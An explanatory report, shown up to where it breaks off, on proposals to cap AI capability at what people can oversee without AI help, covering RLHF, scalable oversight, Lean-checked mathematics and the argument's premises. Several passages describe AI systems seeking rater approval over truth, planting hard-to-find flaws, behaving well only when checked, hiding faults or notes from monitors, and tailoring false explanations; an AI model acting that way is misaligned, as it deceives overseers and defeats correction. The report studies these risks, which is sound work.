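# Limiting AI capability to what humans can oversee without AI assistance

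## The proposal and the problem it answers

Some AI safety researchers hold that developers should not build AI systems more capable than people can oversee without relying on other AI systems to judge for them. In this debate, human oversight means that people can judge an AI system's actions well enough, and soon enough, to correct or stop it. Oversight is unaided when no AI system supplies the judgement, though people may still use tools such as search engines, compilers and software tests. In this report, the unaided limit means the most capable system that people can oversee without AI assistance.

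The proposal responds to a difficulty in getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much of their behavior from people's judgments of their output. This method works when those judgments are sound, but runs into trouble when the models do work that people cannot judge.

### How human judgement trains a model

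Developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large body of writing. The model can then continue almost any document, but this training does not favour helpful or honest answers over other plausible ones. Developers then add this preference through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

It begins with raters, whom the developer usually hires for the purpose. They read a request and two answers from the model, mark the better answer, and do this many thousands of times. The developer then trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual assumption is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

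P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The fitted gap is zero if raters split evenly, and about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, if they choose A nine times in ten. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores, normally with a penalty of strength β for drifting far from the original model. At this stage the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and no person reads most of them.

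Collecting more ratings helps when raters make random errors, but not when they consistently favor the wrong answer. In an invented example, one answer is correct and the other is wrong but better written. Raters who can check the answers pick the correct one 90% of the time, which puts its score 2.2 above the other's. If they get tired and choose at random a fifth of the time, the correct answer's share drops to 82% and its lead to 1.5. It still scores higher, and more ratings would make that result more certain. If the raters can't check the answers, judge by the quality of the writing, and pick the wrong one 70% of the time, the wrong answer leads by 0.85. Adding more raters of the same kind would only measure that lead more precisely.

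Optimisation then enlarges the error. In the idealised mathematics of this training, the best-scoring system multiplies the original model's odds between two answers by e raised to the gap between their scores divided by β. If β is 0.1 and the original model produced both answers equally often, a seven-to-three preference among the raters for the wrong answer becomes odds of about 4,800 to one in its favour. Real training seldom gets that far, and a developer can correct the fault if someone notices it, but that requires someone who can tell which answer is right.

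### Two lines that cross

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to a workshop of researchers, Jan Leike illustrated the problem with two lines. One shows the difficulty of the tasks AI can tackle, which rises as AI advances. The other shows the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays flat because progress in AI doesn't by itself make people better at evaluating its output. Leike, who ran experiments on the subject while at OpenAI, expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to start failing around the point where the lines cross.

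His example was a language model that writes an entire code base, which could have subtle bugs anywhere in it. People are not very good at finding bugs, which is why so much software has them. Raters can still give verdicts past the crossing point, and the reward model will fit those verdicts as well as it fitted the good ones, so the training gives no sign that the verdicts have become worse. Leike saw the same hazard in using AI for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A system rewarded for its proposals would have an incentive to make ones that look good to people but contain a fundamental flaw that people would struggle to find.

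The graph is a sketch with no units on its axes. The flat line for human evaluation is a simplification, because people judge better with training, more time and conventional tools. AI systems also advance unevenly, so the lines may cross for long programs well before they cross for short summaries. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike judged that human evaluation still worked for ordinary conversation with the chatbots of around 2024, because hired raters could usually tell whether a response from ChatGPT or Claude was good.

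Once AI capability exceeds what people can evaluate unaided, a developer can stop there, use AI to help the evaluators, or carry on without adequate evaluation. The unaided limit is the first option. Leike worked on the second, known as scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defined this as supervising AI systems that may be better than their human supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. For example, a second model might point to a suspect line in a program and leave a person to confirm the bug, which is easier than finding it. Leike wanted machines eventually to do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, which the unaided limit reserves for people, so that people could concentrate on expressing what they want.

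Leike's scheme, which sorts tasks into levels, gives a neat way to state the limit. Level one contains the tasks that people can reliably evaluate by themselves. Level two contains tasks that they can evaluate only with the help of an assistant trained solely on level-one tasks, and further levels build on these in the same way. The unaided limit means staying on level one. Leike admitted that he didn't know how to tell reliably which level a given task is on, and worried that a system might become better at this than its supervisors and behave well only where they could check. Stopping at level one also requires identifying which tasks belong there.

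There is a serious argument for carrying on regardless, which is that a model that learns from feedback on work people can judge may apply the same standard to work they can't. Leike called the extreme form, collecting the feedback and hoping for the best, "RLHF YOLO". He and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea using models of the GPT-4 class. A small model played the human supervisor and labelled a set of examples, a larger model trained on those labels, and the researchers checked whether the larger model outperformed the small one. It did on a range of language tasks, though it fell short of what it achieved with correct labels. On reward modelling, which RLHF depends on, it gained very little over the small model. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. He also warned that people differ from small models, so the experiment argues by analogy. The experiment is also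 several model generations old.

### The early statement of the proposal

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, clearly stated the case for limiting AI to what humans can oversee in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, which he posted on 25 January 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. People who work on scalable oversight often motivate it with the "AI CEO", a system that would run a company and so make decisions that no ordinary rater could assess. Krueger argued that nobody should be trying to build such a system.

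He wrote that researchers should instead aim to align AI systems robustly to "simpler" behaviours that unaided humans feel they can competently judge. These humans could use conventional tools, but not help such as AI systems trained by reinforcement learning to do highly interpretive work. He also wanted broad agreement against building AI with more ambitious targets. So the proposal was from the start partly a research programme and partly a norm that other people would have to follow.

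Krueger's main objection to scalable oversight, which he added to the post later, was that it is circular. The case for a system's safety rests on the safety of the assistant that helped check it, and the assistant must be shown to be safe too. In a proof by induction, a mathematician must prove the first step as well as show that each step follows from the one before. Krueger thought nobody had done the equivalent of proving the first step for AI, which would be to build an assistant known to be safe. He also thought that, for anyone who accepts the limit, scalable oversight looks mostly like research into making AI more capable. For example, a developer who wants to train an AI CEO needs good feedback on a CEO's decisions, which scalable oversight is meant to provide.

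In the post, Krueger still saw a use for AI-assisted judgement as an extra filter. Developers would deploy a system only if people with AI assistance and people without it both concluded that it was safe, so the assistance could stop a deployment but couldn't override unaided people's objections. He did not think that limiting systems to simpler behaviours would solve the technical problem. He expected all the available human labour to be too little for robust alignment, so systems would have to learn from fewer human judgements, and researchers would probably need different architectures as well.

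A usable limit has to rest on what people judge correctly, whereas Krueger wrote of behaviours that people *feel* they can competently judge. The difference matters because training on raters' approval tends to produce work that raters feel sure about, whether or not it is right. Testing whether people judge correctly requires tasks whose answers somebody already knows.

Krueger's post also refers to behaviours, meaning what developers train systems to do. The unaided limit applies to capability, which is what a system can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, whether or not anyone asks it to. For example, a model might be able to run a large company while its owner uses it only to sort mail. Read literally, Krueger's rule would do little to restrict this model. The unaided limit forbids it because, as one commenter on his post argued, the danger lies much more in how competent a system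 is than in the job people give it.

### The unaided limit and human-level ability

A limit at what people can oversee is easily mistaken for a limit at what people can do. They come apart in both directions.

People can often check work that they couldn't have produced. Leike treats this as a very general principle, that evaluation is easier than generation. Spectators can see who is winning a match that they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose between smartphones that they couldn't build. People can also tell who won a chess game without understanding the winner's strategy. Computer science has a formal counterpart in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. In areas like these, the limit set by what people can oversee without AI assistance could be far above human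 ability.

The principle may not extend to every task. The match, the phone and the chess game all end in a result that an onlooker can inspect, but much of what people want from AI does not. Leike gave the example of judging whether an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own over a long period, harmed anybody along the way. Waiting to see how things turn out is not an acceptable way to judge that. A good result can also hide bad means, as when a company's profits rise because somebody is falsifying the accounts.

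People are also bad at judging the results of some tasks they can do themselves. At the workshop, Leike conceded that signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours, and that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. Economic policy may be the more important case. Officials make it all the time, but Leike doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which policies are good. An AI system only as capable as a finance ministry might therefore already exceed what humans can oversee without AI assistance.

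AI systems can also produce too much work for humans to oversee, even when each piece is easy to check. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each change to a program gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents submit 500, the reviewer has to skim, sample or fall behind. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this problem in records of 300 million work events from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. Where firms used agents, the obstacle was review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. These findings are evidence of a bottleneck, but they show little about how many errors reviewers missed. The extra comments and revisions could even mean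 that reviewers were catching problems.

Overseers can judge a system's work at a stated error rate and cost only up to some level of difficulty and volume. A system of modest ability can exceed that limit by working fast enough, and a superhuman system can stay within it if it produces few results and they are easy to check.

By late 2026, developers' own figures had made the question practical. *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, in The Decoder, reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai gave that figure in April, up from 25% in October 2024, and said human developers review the code. Anthropic's chief financial officer put its share at "90%-plus", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*. Companies count different things, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cautions that the share across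 the industry has not been measured. Professionals in one survey estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits on AI development that companies would not cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour" reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Like Krueger's post, this ties capability to oversight, but Pachocki's wording would allow AI to do the monitoring.

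## What counts as human oversight without AI assistance

Krueger's rule and Pachocki's proposed milestone both tie AI capability to human oversight, but neither man specified who should oversee a system, which tools they may use, or how often they may be wrong. The limit could vary widely depending on these details, because a hired rater with five minutes and a panel of professors with six months can judge very different work.

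### What overseers do

The least demanding kind of oversight is grading outputs for training. The overseer only has to rank a better answer above a worse one, and the developer can average out mistakes as long as they are random.

An overseer who approves actions before they happen has less room for error. Wrongly allowing an AI agent to delete a database, for example, may be irreversible, and the overseer has to foresee the consequences because there is no finished result to inspect. Understanding a system well enough to predict how it will behave in untested situations is harder still. Someone could correctly approve a thousand of a system's actions and still not know what it would do with access to a bank account.

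*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) uses "human oversight" more narrowly, for the work of people who reduce risks while a system is running. They watch for malfunctions and harmful outputs, then overwrite the output, take over or stop the system. The paper takes from earlier research four conditions for doing this well. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of what their own interventions will do ("epistemic access"), and the power to change what happens ("causal power"). They also need the right intentions and control over their own actions, which tiredness or threats can take away.

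The limit on oversight without AI assistance mainly concerns what overseers can know, but the other conditions for oversight matter too. For example, an overseer who spots a fault but can't stop the system isn't providing useful oversight.

### Who oversees, and how often they may be wrong

Overseers can be lay people, experts or institutions. Ditz and colleagues note that an overseer might be a doctor or judge who can evaluate individual outputs, or someone trained to detect AI failures who is not an expert in the task. In a hospital, one person could monitor the system's technical functions while medical staff assess its recommendations.

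An institution can judge much more than any one of its members, given time and money. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, had 30 mathematicians vet the answers in its second round, Nature reported. That round had four AI teams and ten problems, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), so the mathematicians had at most 40 answers to vet if each team submitted one per problem.

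Institutions also have limits on what they can check. The mathematician Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the most efficient way to pack spheres, to the journal *Annals of Mathematics*. It combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that after years of review, the referees could not certify the proof as a whole. They were checking a human's work, and they had far more time than people usually get to check an AI system's.

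No overseer catches everything, so the limit also needs an acceptable error rate. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 contain serious faults. Overseers who catch 90% of the faults find 18 and miss two. If they also wrongly reject 5% of the sound outputs, they raise 49 false alarms. False alarms matter because an overseer could catch every fault by rejecting everything, which would make the system useless. They also take time, since somebody has to investigate all 67 rejections to find the 18 justified ones.

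Together these parts give a working definition:

A system is within the unaided limit for a set of tasks if its overseers catch enough of its serious faults early enough to correct them, without wrongly rejecting too much of its sound work. The test must specify who the overseers are, which tools they may use, how much time and budget they have, the minimum share of serious faults they must catch, and the maximum share of sound work they may wrongly reject.

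Somebody has to choose the numbers and defend the choice. Catching 80% of serious faults might be enough for advertising copy but would be reckless for a power grid. Once the numbers are chosen, whether a system meets them is a factual question that depends on measured human error rates.

The unaided limit applies to capability, so the set of tasks must include everything the system can do after elicitation, which means drawing out its latent abilities through prompting, further training, tools or longer reasoning. If the system can hide its faults, catching careless slips is not enough, because overseers would catch a smaller share of the hidden faults, which matter most.

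### Which tools are allowed

In *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, Krueger distinguishes conventional tools from AI trained for interpretive work, but many tools fall between the two.

It makes more sense to judge a tool by what it contributes to the verdict than by how it was made. A tool is compatible with unaided oversight if people can work out from stated rules what its output should be, or if they can check for themselves everything in the output that affects their verdict. Allowing only hand-written programs and banning anything that learned from data would be simple, but it would ban many spelling checkers and spam filters, which have little effect on anyone's judgement.

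| Tool | What it contributes | What people still have to do | Compatible with unaided oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Finds and orders pages | Read the pages and weigh them | Yes, without AI-written answers |
| Compiler | Applies the published rules of a programming language | Decide whether the program does what they want | Yes |
| Unit test written by a person | Runs a comparison that a person chose | Choose the cases and the right answers | Yes |
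| The same test written by a model | Runs a comparison that a model chose | Confirm the answers and look for missing cases | Only once people have done both |
| Interpretability tool | Measures a network's inner workings, or interprets them | Work out what the measurements mean | Measurements yes, AI-written interpretations no |
| AI-written summary | Selects what matters | Read the original | No |

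Unit tests are the most awkward case. A unit test runs a small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. A model and a person could write the same test, and the computer would run it in the same way. The difference is who decided what to test. If a model writes ten tests for a program that calculates delivery charges, and all ten use domestic orders, a reviewer can confirm that each expected answer is right and still overlook that no test covers foreign orders. Passing all ten shows only that the program handles those cases correctly. If the reviewer then concludes that the program is ready for use, that judgement relies partly on the model's choice of what to test.

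Search engines raise a milder version of the problem. They commonly rank pages using machine learning, and a low ranking can keep an overseer from seeing an important page. But the overseer can try other queries or another search engine, and reads the pages before reaching a conclusion. The AI-written answers that now often appear above the results are different because they already contain a conclusion.

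Interpretability tools help researchers look inside neural networks. A plot of which parts of a network are active is a measurement, like an X-ray, that the researcher has to interpret. Some researchers also have a language model label what each part appears to represent. A person could check a few dozen of these labels by hand, but not several million, so anyone who uses the full set is relying on the model that wrote it. The same tool can therefore be acceptable when it produces a few labels but count as AI assistance when it produces more than a person can check.

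### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

A computer can check a mathematical proof without using AI, which might seem to avoid these difficulties. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

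According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

OpenAI had vouched more firmly for an earlier, smaller release. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs for the ten results published in August, and took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI described the October manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could be flawed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Outsiders therefore had to do most of the checking.

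A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel does the mechanical part of the checking, confirming that every step of the proof follows from basic logical assumptions, or axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so an AI-written proof that passes is as good as any other. A proof is also stronger than a set of unit tests because it covers every case its statement covers, not only the cases somebody thought to test.

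The kernel is conventional software, and people can work out from its rules what it should accept, but it can still contain bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, points out that Lean has already had a soundness bug, the kind that can let it accept a false proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, so running a proof through more than one reduces the risk. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case, a proof too long for any human to read in full. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full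 confidence" in the proof the next day.

The kernel's check counts as unaided in the sense used here. It involves far more work than anyone could do in a lifetime, but a person following the same rules could reach every one of its results given enough time.

A person still has to find out what the computer has proved. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a Lean file states this correctly, except that its definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. Lean's kernel would then accept a trivial proof that writes each even number as 1 plus an odd number.

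To rule out errors like this, a person has to find the theorem in the code that corresponds to the manuscript's main claim, and read its statement and every definition it depends on. They also have to check that no unproved assumption has been added. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem automatically, but an assumption can also be part of the statement itself, where only a reader will notice that it amounts to assuming the result. Finally, they have to compare the formal statement with the problem that mathematicians posed.

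Checking the formal statement is sometimes much easier than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues found that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and concluded that there was little room for rigging. An expert in the subject could read those nine lines in an afternoon and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

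Of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the manuscript's main theorem, according to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. Anyone who saw the manuscript number next to a successful check could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture.

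A formal statement can also match the manuscript but miss the original problem. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a site hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless the solver proves further properties. The post is hostile to OpenAI, but its objection is specific. Running the kernel again would not settle it, but people who know the physics can do so by comparing the Lean statement with the official description.

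The definitions used in a theorem may also depend on AI judgement. People review additions to Mathlib to a high standard. Lean Pool, a collection of about 900,000 lines of Lean, instead relies on automatic rule checks and language models' judgement so that it can grow faster, according to its entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index. If a theorem's statement used definitions from such a collection and nobody read them, AI would have supplied part of the judgement before the final check began.

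The kernel checks proofs without AI assistance, but matching the formal statement to the theorem is unaided only if people do it. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had yet systematically carried out the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. Many of the results are probably correct, but overseeing them required more than a successful run of the checker.

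### The manuscripts without formal proofs

More than half of the main results had no complete Lean proof, so someone had to read the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs.

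Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the errors, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credited experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. The episode is evidence that unaided oversight can work on this material if mathematicians found the errors by reading, but not if AI systems did the audit.

Seventeen manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release, have known problems, but nobody knows how many problems remain, so nobody can calculate what share the readers have caught. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The manuscripts without formal proofs aren't necessarily false, but nobody can say that the model is within the unaided limit for this kind of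 mathematics, because the working definition requires evidence that overseers catch its faults.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Poor writing may be part of the reason, since a comment that theHigherGeometer quoted in October describes a reader who asked Claude for a better-written version of one proof and got one.

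Claude's rewritten proof differs from the AI-written summaries that the table rules out, because a complete proof contains every step a reader needs to check it. If mathematicians check Claude's version line by line and find no gap, they have established the theorem without taking Claude's word for it. This doesn't show that OpenAI's version was sound, but that hardly matters if they only want to know whether the theorem is true. With a summary, readers have to trust that the omitted steps work.

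Asking an AI system for a verdict counts as AI assistance. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to assess one of the headline results, and the response described it as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Even if that verdict is right, someone who rejected the manuscript because of it would be relying on one OpenAI model to judge another's work.

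### Difficulty and volume

The October release was hard to oversee partly because of the mathematics and partly because there was so much of it, and these problems need different remedies.

More people and more time can solve a problem of volume. If the second round of First Proof needed 30 mathematicians for 40 answers, vetting one result from each of the 372 families would take about 280 at the same ratio. The estimate is rough because some proofs take much longer to check than others, but a well-funded institution could hire that many. They would also need expertise in the right fields. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found it overwhelming just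 to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

Adding reviewers helps much less when the work is hard to understand. If no referee can follow the crucial step of an argument, adding ten more who also can't follow it leaves the step unchecked. Dividing a long proof among reviewers helps only if someone understands how the parts fit together.

Sampling, a common response to volume, has limited value here. If reviewers pick 72 of the 722 manuscripts at random and check them perfectly, they will catch about a tenth of the faulty ones. Even if they find no faults, they can't be sure that the rest are sound, because a release with 28 faulty manuscripts would pass this check about one time in twenty. A developer can use sampling to show that a system's work is mostly good, but not to meet a requirement to catch 90% of serious faults.

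Volume can also make individual items harder to judge. OpenAI's release includes a 62-page proof about a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other unconfirmed results from the same release, so a referee who correctly checks all 62 pages still doesn't know whether the theorem is true. When an AI system builds on its own earlier work, overseers who fall behind can no longer judge new results in isolation.

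The working definition covers both difficulty and volume. Difficulty reduces the share of faults that overseers catch, and volume uses up their time and budget. A developer who reports only the share of faults caught, measured with careful reviewers on a handful of examples, could describe a system as within the limit even though nobody has the staff to oversee it in practice.

### Approval and understanding

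An overseer can have good reason to accept a result without knowing why it is true. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes this distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but regards this as "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied them and convinced himself. The clearest case is the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The checker gives strong grounds for approving the proof, but nobody can yet understand it by reading it.

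Even a readable paper may not explain the proof that a computer checked. OpenAI's September solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a paper and a computer-checked proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean code did reflect a genuine solution, and OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

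A proof checker's approval is often enough for training. A developer who wants a model to produce correct proofs can reward it whenever the checker's kernel accepts one, provided that people wrote or checked the statements being proved. That approval is enough to allow an action only if the check covers the harms the action could cause. In mathematics, people can sometimes state exactly what they want in nine lines. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI agent to run a company without harming anyone, so a proof checker can't do most of the checking there.

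By definition, understanding a system requires more than approving it, and AI can make it hard to tell whether people understand it. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had AI agents write explanations of the proof. A physicist who studies one may understand the argument or only feel that they do. If they can later reconstruct it and spot a deliberately planted error without the AI, they understand it, however they learned it. Comprehension audits, which would test people's understanding of AI systems, therefore need a rule about which AI tools people may use during the test.

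Existing law is much less precise. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in education and the courts. It expects overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, but doesn't specify how deeply they must understand it or what share of its faults they must catch. Ditz and colleagues list the difficulty of defining effective oversight among the main problems with relying on human oversight. They also describe overseers who use decision-support software. The Act doesn't require that software to be free of AI, so a company could comply with Article 14 even if its system were far beyond what humans can oversee without AI assistance.

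Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act's approach to oversight is especially ill-suited to agents, because developers intend them to work largely without people. The EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

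## The argument for the limit, premise by premise

The EU AI Act requires human oversight, but it gives no reason to hold AI capability down to what people can oversee alone. Krueger gave most of a reason in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, spread over a few short remarks. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers should train or use an AI system only where someone can tell its good work from its bad work.
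2. Without AI assistance, people can tell the difference only up to some level of difficulty and volume.
3. AI assistance cannot raise that level in a way that people would be justified in trusting, because somebody would first have to show that the assistant is safe.
4. Developers should therefore limit what their systems are able to do.
5. This limit would be enough to keep AI systems under human control.

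A rule about where people may use a system doesn't forbid building it, so the fourth step needs its own defence. The limit could be worth having even if the fifth step is false, provided the limit removes part of the danger.

### 1. Someone must be able to tell good work from bad

If raters can't tell good work from bad, training reinforces whatever persuades them. Once the system is in use, an owner who can't recognise bad work won't know to correct it.

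The premise is too demanding if read strictly. Nobody can tell in the morning whether a forecast of rain that afternoon is right, but forecasts are still useful because people can compare thousands of them with the weather that followed. Judging work afterwards is good enough when mistakes do little harm and the results are clear, but not when an agent's mistakes can't be undone.

The main objection is that good standards learned on work humans can check will carry over to work they can't, which is the hope behind Leike's "RLHF YOLO". But a model could learn either to give true answers or to give answers its overseers will approve. On tasks where the overseers are always right, both kinds of model give the same answers, so feedback can't favour the truthful one. They differ only where the overseers are wrong, and there the feedback favours the model that seeks approval. If training produces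 the truthful model anyway, the cause must be something other than the feedback, such as the way neural networks learn or the text they learned from earlier.

A developer could rely on this only if several things were true. Training would have to favour truthfulness for some reason other than the overseers' verdicts, and later training would have to preserve it. The model would also have to behave the same way on work that nobody can check, either because it can't recognise such work or because it wouldn't exploit it. Its competence would have to carry over to that work along with its honesty, since an honest model can still make mistakes on harder problems, and its overseers wouldn't notice those either.

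Researchers can test some of these conditions. In December 2022, the AI alignment organisation Conjecture held a written discussion between its own Gabriel Alfour and Paul Christiano of ARC, another alignment organisation. Christiano argued that if a safety method depends on a model being unable to distinguish tests from real use, researchers can check for that ability while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. He favoured methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory. For example, a model with internet access could store notes online, where tools that inspect its neural network would not find them.

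Christiano also described how the tests could mislead. Training with human raters might suppress dangerous behaviour only up to roughly human level, so that failures first appear above that level, where people are least able to see them.

A developer can also test a model on tasks that its raters can't judge but a specialist can. Success on those tasks is evidence that good behaviour carries over. But the developer still has to extrapolate from the hardest work that anyone can check to work that no one can. That may be a reasonable risk for film recommendations. For work that could do serious harm, the premise stands until someone explains why the extrapolation should hold.

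### 2. Unaided people can tell only up to some level

Hardly anyone disputes the modest version of this premise. Referees spent years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture without being able to certify it, and reviewers have limited time. People who work on scalable oversight also accept the premise, because it describes the problem they are trying to solve.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defended a much stronger version in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claimed that for some decisions made by advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also claimed that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

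His example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and every weight in the network would be accurate but useless. People could follow an explanation that gave only the two most important facts, but it would leave out 98 others that contributed and might have changed the result.

Yampolskiy supports the first claim with an argument from data compression. Anyone can encode a decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of N binary digits. A useful explanation must be shorter than that string but keep everything relevant. There are 2^N strings of length N and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. By the same count, any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 512 by ten digits or more.

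The counting is correct, but it concerns all possible strings, nearly all of which are random noise. A decision that works usually does so because of some regularity, and regularities make compression possible. The argument therefore shows that inexplicable decisions could exist, but not how often a useful AI system would make one.

Yampolskiy considers restricting the AI to decisions that it knows it can explain. He rejects this because those decisions would sometimes be worse than the best available, and the loss might itself be unsafe. Supporters of the unaided limit would instead accept some loss of performance so that people can judge the AI's output.

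Another reply is that approving a decision doesn't require completely understanding it. A bank manager can judge whether a loan is sound from the applicant's income and debts, without knowing the network's weights. A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post about how much human time oversight takes, asked what it would mean for people to understand an AI system's action. The answer was that they need to know how good the proposed solution is, even if they don't know the best one. When an AI solves a maze, for instance, people can check where it ended up and how long the route was without knowing why it made each turn.

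Yampolskiy's own chess example supports this reply, but only up to a point. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. The opponent replies 11 times before checkmate. With two possible replies each time, there are 2^11, or 2,048, lines of play to check, which a patient person could do. With 30 possible replies each time, there are about 18 million billion. The idea behind the sacrifice might be equally clear in both cases, but people could check only the shorter proof by hand.

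People can ignore the turns in a maze because nobody cares what happens along the way. But gaps in understanding matter when an overseer has to judge the means as well as the result. Yampolskiy also points out that an advanced AI could tailor a false explanation to what a listener knows and tends to believe. Approval is safer when it is based on something the overseer has checked than on an explanation the overseer found convincing.

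The strong version would also set the limit too low to be useful. If people had to understand every factor in a decision, they would have to give up the hundred-fact mortgage model, which is far less capable than a current chatbot. They would have to distrust one another too, since, as Yampolskiy notes, most people can't explain how they recognise a face. The argument for the limit needs only the modest version, with the level to be determined by measurement.

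### 3. AI assistance cannot raise the level with justified trust

Krueger called the missing first step the "base case for the induction", meaning an assistant that people have already shown to be safe. People might then use it to show that a slightly more capable assistant is safe, and repeat this until they reach very capable systems.

Each later step would also have to be very reliable. If each step had a 95% chance of producing another safe assistant, all of ten steps would succeed only about 60% of the time.

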